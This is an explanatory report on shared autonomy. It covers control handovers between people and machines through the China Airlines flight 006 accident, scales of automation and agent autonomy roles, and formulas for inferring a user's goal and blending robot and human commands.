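# Shared autonomy between people and AI systems: how control is handed back and forth

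## What shared autonomy is and why handovers fail

In shared autonomy, a person and a machine share control of one task, either at the same time or in turns. Examples include a driver whose car helps hold the lane, and a programmer whose coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs commands) stops to ask before it deletes something. Any transfer of control between the two is a handover. It is called a takeover when control goes from the machine to the person, and a handback when it goes from the person to the machine. Handovers get so much attention because a capable person and a capable machine can still fail when one relieves the other, as happened when an airliner nearly crashed in 1985.

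### China Airlines flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board. Almost ten hours into the flight, it was cruising at 41,000 feet about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco. The crew had spent nearly all of that time monitoring automatic systems. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs the sequence of events from the flight data recorder, often to the second.

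To keep the wings level, the autopilot could move only the ailerons and spoilers, the wing surfaces that bank the aircraft. It did not use the rudder, the tail surface a pilot normally uses to counter the sideways pull of a dead engine. It could also turn the control wheel only about 23 degrees.

Shortly after 10:11, following some turbulence, the automatic throttle system commanded more thrust. Three engines responded, but the fourth, the outermost on the right wing, stayed near idle. The uneven thrust tended to yaw and roll the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot turned the wheel left to compensate, by about 7 degrees at 10:12:30. Twelve seconds later the weak engine flamed out. The wheel moved to about 20 degrees and then, at 10:13:43, to 22.9 degrees, the autopilot's limit. The wings had stayed within a few degrees of level until then, but now the aircraft began to roll slowly to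 the right, passed through wings-level at 10:13:58 and kept rolling.

The captain was watching the airspeed, which had been falling since the flameout. The flight engineer was trying to restart the engine, 11,000 feet above the highest altitude where a restart could be expected to work, and the first officer was radioing for a lower altitude. At about 10:14:30 the captain released the altitude hold and dialled a nose-down command into the autopilot. He did not notice that the aircraft was by then banking about 20 degrees to the right. His command changed only the pitch, and the autopilot kept controlling roll to follow the navigation track. The speed still did not recover, so at 10:14:50, with the aircraft banked at 64 degrees, he disengaged the autopilot to push the nose down by hand.

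Over the next three or four seconds the control wheel returned to centre, removing the correction the autopilot had been holding. By 10:15:00 the wheel was 59 degrees to the right, in the direction of the roll, and seven seconds later it was 57 degrees to the left. The aircraft went through a full roll, with its nose almost 70 degrees below the horizon, and lost 10,310 feet in 33 seconds. Inside cloud, the pilots believed their attitude instruments had failed, and the flight engineer believed the other three engines had failed too. The NTSB found that the engines had kept running and that the pilots had most likely become spatially disoriented. The captain regained control only after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet. He landed at San Francisco with the outer parts of both horizontal stabilizers missing. Two people were seriously injured.

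So the roll began almost a minute before the handover. The handover made it worse, but even if it had gone perfectly, the captain would have taken over an aircraft in a very steep bank.

The NTSB and the cognitive scientist Donald Norman disagreed about what was to blame. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) argued that this masking was the fault of a design that compensated silently, and that the crew had too little time to find the cause and act. The NTSB thought they had more than enough, since over three minutes passed between the loss of thrust and the loss of control, and crews on two earlier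 flights had dealt with the same engine losing thrust without further incident.

Norman and the NTSB disagree less than they appear to, because they measure the captain's time to respond from different moments. Norman counts from the point where the autopilot reached its limit, 67 seconds before the captain disengaged it. The NTSB counts from the first loss of thrust, two and a half minutes earlier. In that interval the captain had time to act but little reason to. The attitude indicator showed wings that were level or nearly so, and the heading barely changed. Apart from the airspeed, the only sign of the problem was the slowly turning control wheel, which he was not holding and did not regularly scan.

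Fatigue is a popular third explanation. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) lists it with boredom, forgotten training and a lack of instrument indications. It was 2:14 a.m. in Taipei at the time of the upset, and the captain had slept for about two hours during the flight. The NTSB considered fatigue but decided that his performance did not support it. That judgment deserves more weight than a short retelling twenty years later, though it rests on interviews and recorded control movements because the cockpit voice recorder kept only thirty minutes and had recorded over the upset before anyone switched it off.

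### Transfer, state and goals

The accident contains three different faults, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

A handover can fail during the transfer itself. Under Boeing's training manual, pilots who lost an engine on autopilot were to trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred before disengaging the autopilot. The captain did not use the rudder before he lost control, so he took over an aircraft that was far out of balance. Transfers can also go wrong when nobody has asked for one. In 1994 an ATR-72 airliner was collecting ice near Chicago, and the crew did not know that its autopilot was countering a tendency to turn right. As Sheridan and Nadler recount, the autopilot disengaged as designed when it reached its limit. The aircraft rolled sharply right, and the surprised crew could not recover it.

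Another fault is that the person may not know what state the system is in. The flight 006 captain knew that an engine had failed and that he was losing speed, but not how much correction the autopilot was applying or, later, how far the aircraft had banked. He was out of the loop, meaning that he had been monitoring for so long that he had lost track of the situation or was no longer ready to act. This fault can cause a crash even without a deliberate handover. In 1972 the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 were busy with a landing-gear light when somebody inadvertently switched off the autopilot's altitude hold. They did not notice, and the aircraft descended slowly into the Florida Everglades.

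The remaining fault was a mismatch of goals. The captain was trying to regain speed, while the autopilot was set in roll to hold the navigation track, which it could do only with the ailerons and spoilers. The NTSB pointed out that countering a dead engine in this way makes the aircraft slip sideways, which adds drag and reduces airspeed. The autopilot's correction was therefore worsening the loss of speed that the captain was trying to fix. No display showed him this, and he had no way to set the autopilot to put speed before heading. The NTSB did not analyse the accident in terms of goals, but this reading follows from the mechanics it describes.

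Norman's remedy addresses both state and goals. He imagines that the captain had given control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. A person flying by hand would probably have remarked, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would have started looking for the reason. A thought experiment proves little, but Norman also gives a real case. In a report filed with NASA in 1987, a three-engine jet at 35,000 feet was leaking fuel from one wing while its autopilot quietly compensated for the imbalance. The second officer casually mentioned a puzzling fuel reading. The captain sent him to look out of a cabin window, and then noticed that the control wheel was cocked to one side. The second officer's remark had led the crew to discover that the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

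Human partners don't always catch problems in time, though. Norman also cites a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew member took between thirty seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem. On flight 006, the first officer told the captain that the aircraft was banking right, but only at about the time of the disconnection. The important thing seems to be that a person or machine points out the problem early, while the correction is still small. Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to build this into a machine, and he thought the usual substitute, an alarm for every threshold, was part of the problem.

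### Terms

Most of the terms describe who gives commands, when they give them, and who is allowed to change the arrangement. The last two concern what each party knows.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blended control | Both parties give commands at the same moment and the system combines them. | A driver and a lane-keeping system both turn the steering wheel, and the car follows their combined force. |
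| Traded control | One party controls at a time, and control passes between them. | A robot arm reaches for a cup by itself, then stops so that the operator can steer the grasp. |
| Takeover | Control passes from the machine to the person. | A self-driving system meets roadworks that it cannot handle, and the driver starts steering. |
| Handback | Control passes from the person to the machine. | A programmer repairs one function by hand and then tells the coding agent to continue. |
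| Adjustable autonomy | The person, the machine or both can raise or lower the machine's freedom to act while the task runs. | Halfway through a job, a programmer starts requiring approval for every command that a coding agent runs. |
| Mixed initiative | Either party may start a contribution, a question or a handover. | A coding agent asks which of two files the user meant, and later the user interrupts it with a correction. |
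| Situation awareness | A party perceives what is happening, understands it and anticipates what comes next. | A driver sees brake lights ahead, realises that traffic is stopping and expects the car to slow down. |
| Common ground | Both parties know the same things about the task, its goals and its progress, and each knows that the other knows them. | A robot arm signals which cup it will pick up, and the operator confirms the choice. |

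The literature uses terms much less consistently than the table does, and its two umbrella terms, "shared autonomy" and "shared control", overlap heavily. *Shared-Control Teleoperation Paradigms on a Soft Growing Robot Manipulator* (2021) uses "shared control" broadly, for any situation in which a human and a robotic agent work together on a common task. This includes robots that run by themselves and give the user control only when things get difficult. *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development* (2019) uses the term only for a driver and an automated system steering one task through a single input, such as a steering wheel, and uses "cooperative control" for anything broader. *Independence in the Home* (2023) uses "shared control" for an assistive robot adjusting its own level of autonomy, which is listed in the table as adjustable autonomy.

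Papers differ even on whether acting together and taking turns are distinct. *Exploring Large Language Models to Facilitate Variable Autonomy for Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) uses the phrase "shared-control (or traded-control)", as though the two were the same. *Towards A Multidimensional Perspective on Shared Autonomy*, by Schilling, Kopp and colleagues (2016), presents them as opposites, with the user and the robot working concurrently in shared control and alternating in traded control.

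Existing definitions of "shared autonomy" fix the term "only roughly", according to *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)* (2022). In what Schilling and colleagues call the classical view, the machine handles the low-level details of a task and hands control to a user whenever it cannot cope. They consider this too thin, because it treats the machine as a clever tool and leaves out the negotiation between partners. On their account, two parties can divide a task at the level of intentions, of strategies or of the means of carrying them out, and can change the division as they work. Usage was still split a decade after they wrote. Two papers on machines that work from a person's intent use different terms in their titles, "shared autonomy" in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026)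 and "shared control" in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026).

The wide sense is more useful for discussing handovers, because a single system may blend commands in one part of a task and trade control in another. This report therefore uses "shared autonomy" to cover both, and "blended control" for the narrow sense of "shared control", even where a cited paper uses a different term.

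### Where the subject comes from

One root of shared autonomy is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a machine, often a distant one, and watches while it carries them out. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank studied this in the 1970s and in 1978 published a ten-level scale of automation that later authors still cite. Almost thirty years later, Sheridan and Nadler reviewed 37 accidents and other failures in aviation, shipping, medicine and process control. They attributed almost all of them to poor design of the human-machine system rather than to random failure of the machine or the person.

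The other root is mixed-initiative computing, which developed around interactive software. The program may offer a suggestion or ask a question without waiting for a command, so its designers have to decide when an interruption is worth the user's attention.

The computer scientist Eric Horvitz brought the two concerns together in *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a memo for a planned century-long programme of studies at Stanford University. One of its eighteen proposed topics was collaboration between people and machines. Under that topic, Horvitz named the transfer of control as a key consideration for cars, planes and surgical tools, and cited flight 006 as a troubling example. He asked for methods that would let people and machines interleave their contributions fluidly, and for machines that could explain their reasoning, a concern related to his 2007 account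 of mutual understanding. Under a separate topic, safety, he asked whether a system could recognise that it did not know enough to act and turn to a person for help, which the flight 006 autopilot could not do.

### The working parts

Designers of a shared-autonomy system must first decide how much the machine may do without being asked, and who can change that during the task. If the person is also giving commands, the machine has to infer the goal behind them, and an arbitration rule has to turn the person's and the machine's inputs into one action. Other rules determine when the machine should act, ask or wait. When the machine reaches its limits, a person must take over, with enough time and situation awareness to do it well. To do so, the person needs to know who is in control and what the system is doing. Control then has to return to the machine, sometimes after the person has changed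 the task. Throughout, the person and the machine each need to be able to see the other's goals and plans. Software agents now bring all of these problems to ordinary office work, where the handover is often an approval prompt or a stop button.

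## Levels of delegation and how they are adjusted

Designers have long described a machine's freedom to act as a position on a scale, from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. The best-known version has ten levels and comes from undersea robotics. In the 1970s, divers were nearing the limit of the depths at which they could work, and nobody could yet build a robot that would do one-of-a-kind jobs alone. The practical option was to give a remotely operated arm a modest computer and divide the work between the computer and an operator at the surface. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed ways to share such work and introduced the ten-level scale.

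### The ten-level scale

Later writers usually quote the scale in a shortened wording from 2000, which the table paraphrases.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Makes every decision and carries it out |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses one and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses among those and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follows the suggestion or ignores it |
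| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Acts after a limited time unless the person objects | Can veto the action within that time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learns afterwards what happened |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Learns only what the computer passes on |
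| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

The scale measures different things at different levels. From level 2 to level 4, the computer takes over more of the choosing. Levels 5 and 6 concern consent. If the person stays silent, the computer waits at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6. At levels 7, 8 and 9, the computer always acts on its own, and the levels differ only in how much it tells the person.

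The autopilot of China Airlines flight 006 would have had two different levels. For roll it was near level 8, because the captain could find out what it was doing but had to look. For pitch it was lower, because he was dialling in commands himself. A single level for the whole autopilot would have averaged the two and described neither accurately. The automation researchers Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman argued more generally that a level is most useful when it describes one subtask, because a level for a whole job averages over its parts.

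### A level for each stage

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) replaced the single scale of automation with four, one for each stage of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An air traffic control system, for example, might collect radar returns, predict that two aircraft will pass too close, recommend that one climb, and transmit the instruction. A designer can automate each stage fully, partly or not at all, independently of the others.

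Parasuraman and colleagues offered the model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. The designer picks a provisional level for each stage, then considers whether the person's workload would be bearable and whether the person would still understand the situation, or grow complacent and lose skill. Next, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how harmful a wrong action would be, and may change the levels again. The effects on people come first because automation changes what people do, as well as replacing some of it.

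The model can describe a system that gathers and sorts everything automatically but leaves the decision to a person. This division can be less safe than it looks. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that AI tools meant to support people's decision-making often automate it by accident. When the tool replaces a person's own analysis, that person may become a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less. They did not measure this effect, but their argument shows why a designer should set the analysis level as deliberately as the decision level.

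### Five roles for an agent's user

A software agent can carry out all four stages by itself, so a developer can easily raise every level at once. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. It distinguishes five levels by the role that remains for the user.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user still controls |
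|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps when called, and may suggest actions | Plans the work, and starts or approves every action |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan and the agent's work, takes over any part at any time, and hands parts back |
| Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Gives feedback, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may have no way to take over |
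| Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Sets conditions for approval in advance, supplies passwords, and accepts or rejects actions |
| Observer | Plans and does everything | Reads the activity log and can press an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues follow one agent, with the same tools and request, through all five roles to show that the roles don't depend on the model. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and some of the relevant articles are behind paywalls or login screens. If the user is a collaborator, the agent reports that it can't read an article, and the user decides whether it matters. If the user is an approver, the agent asks for passwords at login screens and skips anything else it can't open. If the user is an observer, the agent changes its plan and carries on.

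The consultant and the approver both answer the agent's questions, but the agent has decided more before it asks an approver. For example, it asks a consultant what the final report should look like, but asks an approver to confirm a format it has already picked.

In the table, the biggest change for handovers is between collaborator and consultant. A collaborative agent must let control pass in both directions and keep a representation of progress that both parties can see. With a consulting agent, the user may be able to influence the work only by sending messages. A developer who moves a product up this one level may therefore remove the user's ability to take over.

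The framework's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can still have high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. On this view, a developer can't excuse a product's high autonomy by saying the model is now good enough to work alone, because someone still chose to let it do so.

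The claim is right about permissions, but users can change the level in practice without changing a setting. An approver who clicks "yes" without reading is close to being an observer. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping as an open problem.

The test they propose also makes an agent's level depend on its capability. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it counts as fully autonomous if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, a standby user adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until it succeeds. The agent's level is the least user involvement with which it passes. A developer could therefore swap in a stronger model, leave the rest of the design alone, and get a higher level because the agent passes with less help. It seems more accurate to say that capability limits which levels are sensible, and that the developer chooses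 among those.

### One task under both schemes

Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's flight home and she asks an AI agent to rebook the trip. A reasonable arrangement might look like this.

| Part of the task | What the agent does | Level on the ten-level scale | Nearest user role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching (acquiring information) | Checks every airline on the route and reports where it looked | 7 | Observer |
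| Comparing (analysing information) | Ranks flights by price, arrival time and risk of a missed connection, and explains the ranking if she asks | 8 | Observer |
| Choosing | Asks whether she would rather arrive late tonight or tomorrow morning, then offers three flights | 3 | Consultant |
| Paying (carrying out the action) | Fills in the booking form and buys the ticket once she confirms | 5 | Approver |

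The five roles describe whole agents, so the user of this agent would probably count as a consultant, because it asks about her preferences. That label fits how the agent chooses, but it doesn't show that the agent searches without her or that it needs her consent to pay. She would be a collaborator if she could take over the browser, pick her own seat and then let the agent continue.

Comparing is the part she is most likely to overlook. If the agent discards every flight with an overnight stop before it offers her three, it has already made part of her choice. She sees no prompt, because the agent is nominally only analysing. Holmberg and colleagues warn about this accidental automation. The agent can easily remedy it by stating which flights it left out and why.

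Payment shows how much neighbouring levels can differ. At level 6, the agent would hold a seat and buy it after ten minutes unless she objected. This protects her if she is looking at her phone, but if she is asleep it amounts to level 7, where the agent buys the ticket and tells her afterwards. It also matters whether she can undo the purchase. If the fare is fully refundable, she might lose very little by letting the agent buy first and report later. The ten-level scale leaves out reversibility, which in practice may matter more than a difference of one or two levels.

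### Who moves the level

The traveller may want a different level of delegation halfway through, perhaps because she is about to go into a meeting. Automation is called adaptable if the person changes the level, and adaptive if the system changes it in response to an event in the task, a drop in the person's performance or a physiological sign of overload.

People who set the level of delegation themselves don't always set it well. *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) describes an experiment with a simulated crane in which users could continue with the automation or work manually. Their decision depended on how accurate they thought the automation was and how easy the task was to do by hand. A person who misjudges the automation's accuracy is therefore likely to delegate too much or too little.

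An adaptive system can help when the person is too busy to ask for help, which is when an adaptable one is hardest to use. But if the rebooking agent raises its own level during the meeting, the traveller may come out believing that it is still waiting for her approval. Miller and Parasuraman described this as a trade-off in which a system that manages itself saves the person the attention needed to manage it but becomes harder to predict.

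In 2007 they proposed easing the trade-off with a delegation interface. It borrows from team sports, where a single call starts a plan that every player already knows. The person calls a "play" and adds constraints, and the system works out the remaining details within them. The interface relies on a shared model of the task, which breaks each play into subtasks and lists the alternative ways of doing them. The person can therefore give a one-word order when time is short, or specify individual steps when there is more time.

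The traveller might call the play "get me home" and add that she must arrive by nine tomorrow without an overnight stop, that the fare must stay under $400, and that the agent must ask before paying. She doesn't choose numbered levels, because the level for each decision follows from what she has fixed and what she has left open. Her constraints also settle in advance that the agent must come back to her if no flight meets them.

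The undersea work of the 1970s already included something close to a play. SUPERMAN, a control system for a robot arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, let an operator record a routine for removing a nut from a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, turned it by 180 degrees and pulled. If it met more than a set resistance, which meant the nut was still attached, the arm let go, went back and turned it again. Once the nut came free, the program returned control to the operator. The operator could save the routine, run it on nuts in other positions by pressing a button, and interrupt it by pulling on the control stick.

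Somebody has to write plays in advance and foresee where they will fail. Hornbæk and colleagues cite research on home automation, for example, in which people who lived with automated lighting, motion detectors and audio systems found them inflexible and difficult to manage. Software agents make plays easier to write because users can state them in ordinary language, and coding agents let users set in advance which commands need approval. But ordinary language is ambiguous. "No overnight stop", for example, might or might not rule out a connection at three in the morning.

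### Objections to a single line

In 2004 Jeffrey Bradshaw, who studies teamwork between people and software, and his colleagues argued that autonomy has several dimensions, including self-sufficiency (what a machine can do without help) and self-directedness (how free it is from outside control). They also distinguished between what a machine is able to do, what it is permitted to do and what it is obliged to do. An agent that lacks the traveller's card number and an agent that she has forbidden to use the card will both stop at the payment page. She can help the first by typing in the number, but she has to change the second agent's permissions. The claim that autonomy is separate from capability is a newer version of the same distinction.

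Despite these objections, levels can still serve as a measure of permission alone, but coactive design, an approach to building human-machine teams, is harder to reconcile with them. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, puts interdependence at the centre of design, whereas earlier approaches such as adjustable autonomy looked for the best point between manual control and full autonomy. A machine that can do more by itself still has to coordinate its work with other people's.

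A designer using coactive design lists what each part of a task requires and asks who can do that part alone, who needs help and who could do it better with help. The answers determine what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other. In the rebooking example, the agent can compare two hundred fares faster than the traveller, but only she knows that tomorrow's meeting could move. The design must therefore let her see and change the deadline the agent has assumed.

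Flight 006 supports this approach. A list of who depended on whom would probably have revealed that the autopilot relied on the captain to use the rudder, which a correct level for the autopilot would not have shown. However, the designer has to do the laborious analysis again for every part of the task, and it gives no simple figure for comparing products.

In 2020 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed treating automation and human control as separate axes, rather than assuming that more of one must mean less of the other. A design can then be high on both. One of his examples is a phone camera, which sets the focus and exposure automatically while the user frames the picture, decides when to take it and can delete it. A bicycle gives its rider high control with little automation, and an airbag is highly automated and gives the passenger no control.

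Shneiderman is right that a whole product can combine high automation with high human control, but his examples work because the machine and the person control different things. A camera, for example, sets the exposure while the user chooses when to take the picture. If the camera also chose when, the user would lose control over that decision, however many other controls remained, so automation still trades off against human control within a single decision. Designers can automate the decisions that users don't care about, and add previews and an undo button for the others. The four-stage model already allows part of this, since a system can be highly automated in analysis and leave the choice to a person.

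### What a single scale is still good for

Around 2017, after the engineer David Kaber criticised the existing frameworks, human-factors researchers argued over whether levels help anyone design a system. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of his criticism. They wrote that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so the models' predictions can differ from what happens in practice. They wanted researchers to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real operating environments face.

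In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the four-stage model he had helped create. He based his defence on the "degree of automation", a combined measure that rises with higher levels of automation and with automation of later stages. He linked this measure to trade-offs in human performance. He also argued that simplifying the model in some places and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns, though this leaves the dispute about prediction open.

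Miller (2017) pointed out that relationships between people and automation vary continuously and in many dimensions, while any set of levels divides them into blocks. The blocks can reveal some cause-and-effect patterns, but they lose details that a designer of the interaction needs, and better data would not fix this problem. His criticism carries some weight because he had spent years designing delegation interfaces, in which the person specifies those details.

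A level of delegation is therefore poor evidence that one whole system will be safer or work better than another, but it precisely describes who makes the final decision on a single action. "Suggest it", "do it if I agree", "do it unless I object" and "do it and tell me" are different instructions, and people who confuse them will be surprised at a handover. The ten-level scale distinguishes these instructions more clearly than the five user roles do.

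A level on a single scale can also serve as a ceiling. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would confirm that an agent with a given model, tools and environment operates at or below a stated level. Adding a tool could invalidate the certificate. They also caution against reading too much into the level, because an agent that can earn money after one click of approval may be about as risky as one that needs no click. A ceiling is more informative when it applies to a particular action, as when the traveller lets her agent search freely but never buy a ticket at a level above 5.

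## Inferring the person's goal and blending two sets of commands

A level of delegation settles who makes a decision, but when a person and a machine steer at the same time, the machine also needs to estimate where the person is trying to go. A woman using a joystick to move a robot arm towards one of two cups on a table could say which cup she wants, but many goals are hard to put into words, such as the exact spot where an object should go or the size of a bite of food. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) also cites earlier work suggesting that people and robots cooperate less well when the person has to spell out each goal. The system it describes, like many others, infers the goal from the person's movements instead.

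### From a movement to a goal

The obvious method, assuming that she wants the cup nearest to the robot's hand, can mislead, as a worked example in Losey's lecture slides *Shared Autonomy* (2024) shows. A hand starts at (0, 5) and has reached (5, 3). The near goal, at (5, 2), is 1 unit away, and the far goal, at (8, 3), is 3 units away. If the probability of a goal is inversely proportional to its distance, the near goal gets 0.75. But the hand has taken an almost direct route towards the far goal and a roundabout one towards the near goal. When Losey compares the direct distance to each goal with the length of the actual route, the far goal becomes slightly more likely, at 0.52 to 0.48.

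The usual formula builds on this idea by measuring how much effort the movement would have wasted if the person had been heading for a given goal. This wasted effort is called the excess cost. To find it, the system adds the effort used so far to the least effort needed to finish, then subtracts the least effort needed for the whole journey from the start.

P(goal given the movement) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−excess cost)

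P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before any movement, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the cost is 1 unit per 10 centimetres of travel. The woman's path so far is 2 centimetres longer than necessary for the blue cup and 16 centimetres longer than necessary for the red one, so the excess costs are 0.2 and 1.6. With equal priors, the blue cup scores exp(−0.2) = 0.82 and the red cup exp(−1.6) = 0.20. Dividing each score by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.80 and 0.20.

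Only the difference between the two costs matters here. A difference of 1.4 makes the blue cup about four times as likely as the red one. If she has chosen the red cup on four mornings out of five, the prior cancels that advantage, and the same movement leaves the two cups almost equally likely.

Losey also multiplies the costs by a number, β, which sets how closely the system expects a person to follow the lowest-cost route. Doubling the costs in the example would raise the blue cup's probability to 0.94, and halving them would lower it to 0.67. A low β makes sense for someone with a tremor, because the system then infers less from a detour about where she is going.

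The exponential comes from a model of behaviour called maximum entropy inverse optimal control. In this model, people usually choose efficient routes but sometimes choose inefficient ones, and the probability of a route falls exponentially as its cost rises. Researchers can write the cost function by hand, as Javdani and colleagues did, or learn it from demonstrations.

A robot that is already helping can distort this evidence. Losey's shortcut considers only where the hand started and where it is now, and the robot may have caused part of that movement. If the robot has pulled the arm towards the blue cup, the arm's position counts as evidence for the blue cup, the probability rises, and the robot pulls harder. Javdani and colleagues avoid this loop by scoring only the joystick inputs. At each moment, their system compares the lowest cost of finishing from the current position with the cost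 of finishing after the person's latest input. The difference is the excess cost of that input, and the system adds up these differences over time.

### Blending the commands

Once the robot has an estimate of the goal, it can compute a command of its own and mix it with hers. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa set out a general account of this in 2013, and it became one of the most widely used approaches to blended control. Its commonest form is a weighted average:

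command = (1 − α) × person + α × robot

The weight α runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the robot does. It usually rises with the system's confidence about the goal. One simple measure of confidence is the gap between the highest and lowest goal probabilities, which for the two cups is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60.

Suppose α is 0.6. The woman pushes the joystick straight to the right, a command of (1, 0), where the first number is movement to the right and the second is movement forwards. The robot's command is (0.6, 0.8), straight towards the blue cup. The blend is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76 to the right and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 forwards. The arm moves along (0.76, 0.48), about 32 degrees away from the direction she is pushing. It also moves about 10 percent more slowly than it would under either command alone, because two commands that point in different directions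 partly cancel.

A change in α is a small handover. If the system's confidence suddenly dropped and α fell to 0, the arm would swing by those 32 degrees even though the woman had not moved her hand. Something similar but much more violent happened to the pilots of flight 006 when the autopilot's correction disappeared within seconds. Traded control is the extreme case of the formula, in which α jumps between 0 and 1. Dragan and Srinivasa showed that such automatic takeovers, and several methods that nudge a person towards a goal or along a fixed path, are all forms of blending that use different rules for α.

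In their experiments, Dragan and Srinivasa measured confidence as max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the nearest target and D is a cut-off. If D is 20 centimetres, confidence is zero until the hand comes within 20 centimetres of a cup, and reaches 0.6 at 8 centimetres. This measure is quick to compute, but it also rises when the hand merely passes the blue cup on its way to the red one. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025), a review of assistive and medical systems, describes other designs in which α depends on how close the robot is to an obstacle or how hard the person is pushing.

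All the rules based on confidence provide help too late. On a crowded table, several goals may stay plausible until the hand has almost reached one of them, and by then the person has done most of the work.

### Helping before the goal is certain

Some movements are useful whichever goal the person has. If the person might want either of two cups on the far side of the table, a robot arm can start moving forwards straight away. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) builds on this observation. It treats the person's goal as a hidden part of the situation and has the robot choose the movement with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the possible goals.

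For each goal g, the system computes Q_g, the cost of making a particular movement now and then finishing in the best way for that goal. It weights these costs by the current probabilities and adds them:

expected cost of a movement = Σ P(g) × Q_g(movement)

Suppose a step forwards saves 1 unit of cost for either cup, while a step to the left saves 1 unit for the left cup and wastes 1 unit for the right one. When the cups are equally likely, the expected saving is 1 for a step forwards and 0 for a step to the left, so the robot goes forwards. When the left cup's probability reaches 0.80, the expected saving from a step to the left is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, and the robot begins to veer left as well. If the hand is directly between the cups, no movement helps with both, and the assistance grows with confidence much as it does in blending.

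This averaging is an approximation. The exact problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden, and solving it is generally intractable for continuous movements. Javdani and colleagues therefore calculate as though the goal will become known at the next step, so that the robot can always finish with the benefit of hindsight. This is why they call the method hindsight optimization. It makes the future look cheaper than it really is, and it means that the robot never moves just to find out what the person wants. They see little harm in that, because the joystick keeps supplying information anyway, and they expect people to dislike a robot that treats them as an oracle to consult. (When a machine should stop and ask is a separate problem.)

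In their later experiments, the robot updates its command fifty times a second and adds it to the person's. The deliberately crude cost function adds cost at a constant rate while the hand is far from a target, and that rate falls towards zero as the hand gets close. The assistance therefore fades near the end, and the person makes the final adjustment.

### Faster, but not always better liked

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell first tested the method with ten people who had experience in robotics but had never used this system. Each person steered a robot arm with two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, picking up each object once with hindsight optimization and once with blending based on Dragan and Srinivasa's version. They finished significantly faster (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks significantly less (p = 0.021) with hindsight optimization.

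The participants still leaned towards blending. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization). When asked how much they would like to use each system, they rated blending 4.9 out of 7 and hindsight optimization 4.1. Neither result was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with ten people, but they felt significantly less in control with hindsight optimization. One participant admitted getting faster with practice but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

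The joystick recordings suggest a reason. Some of the people who preferred hindsight optimization had adapted by letting the robot do most of the moving and pushing the joystick only enough to show which object they wanted. One never used the joystick along one of the three axes, because the assistance always moved the robot in that direction, towards every object. People who preferred blending often steered against the robot, even though they too finished sooner with its help. Hindsight optimization assumes that people ignore the assistance when they steer, but both groups responded to it.

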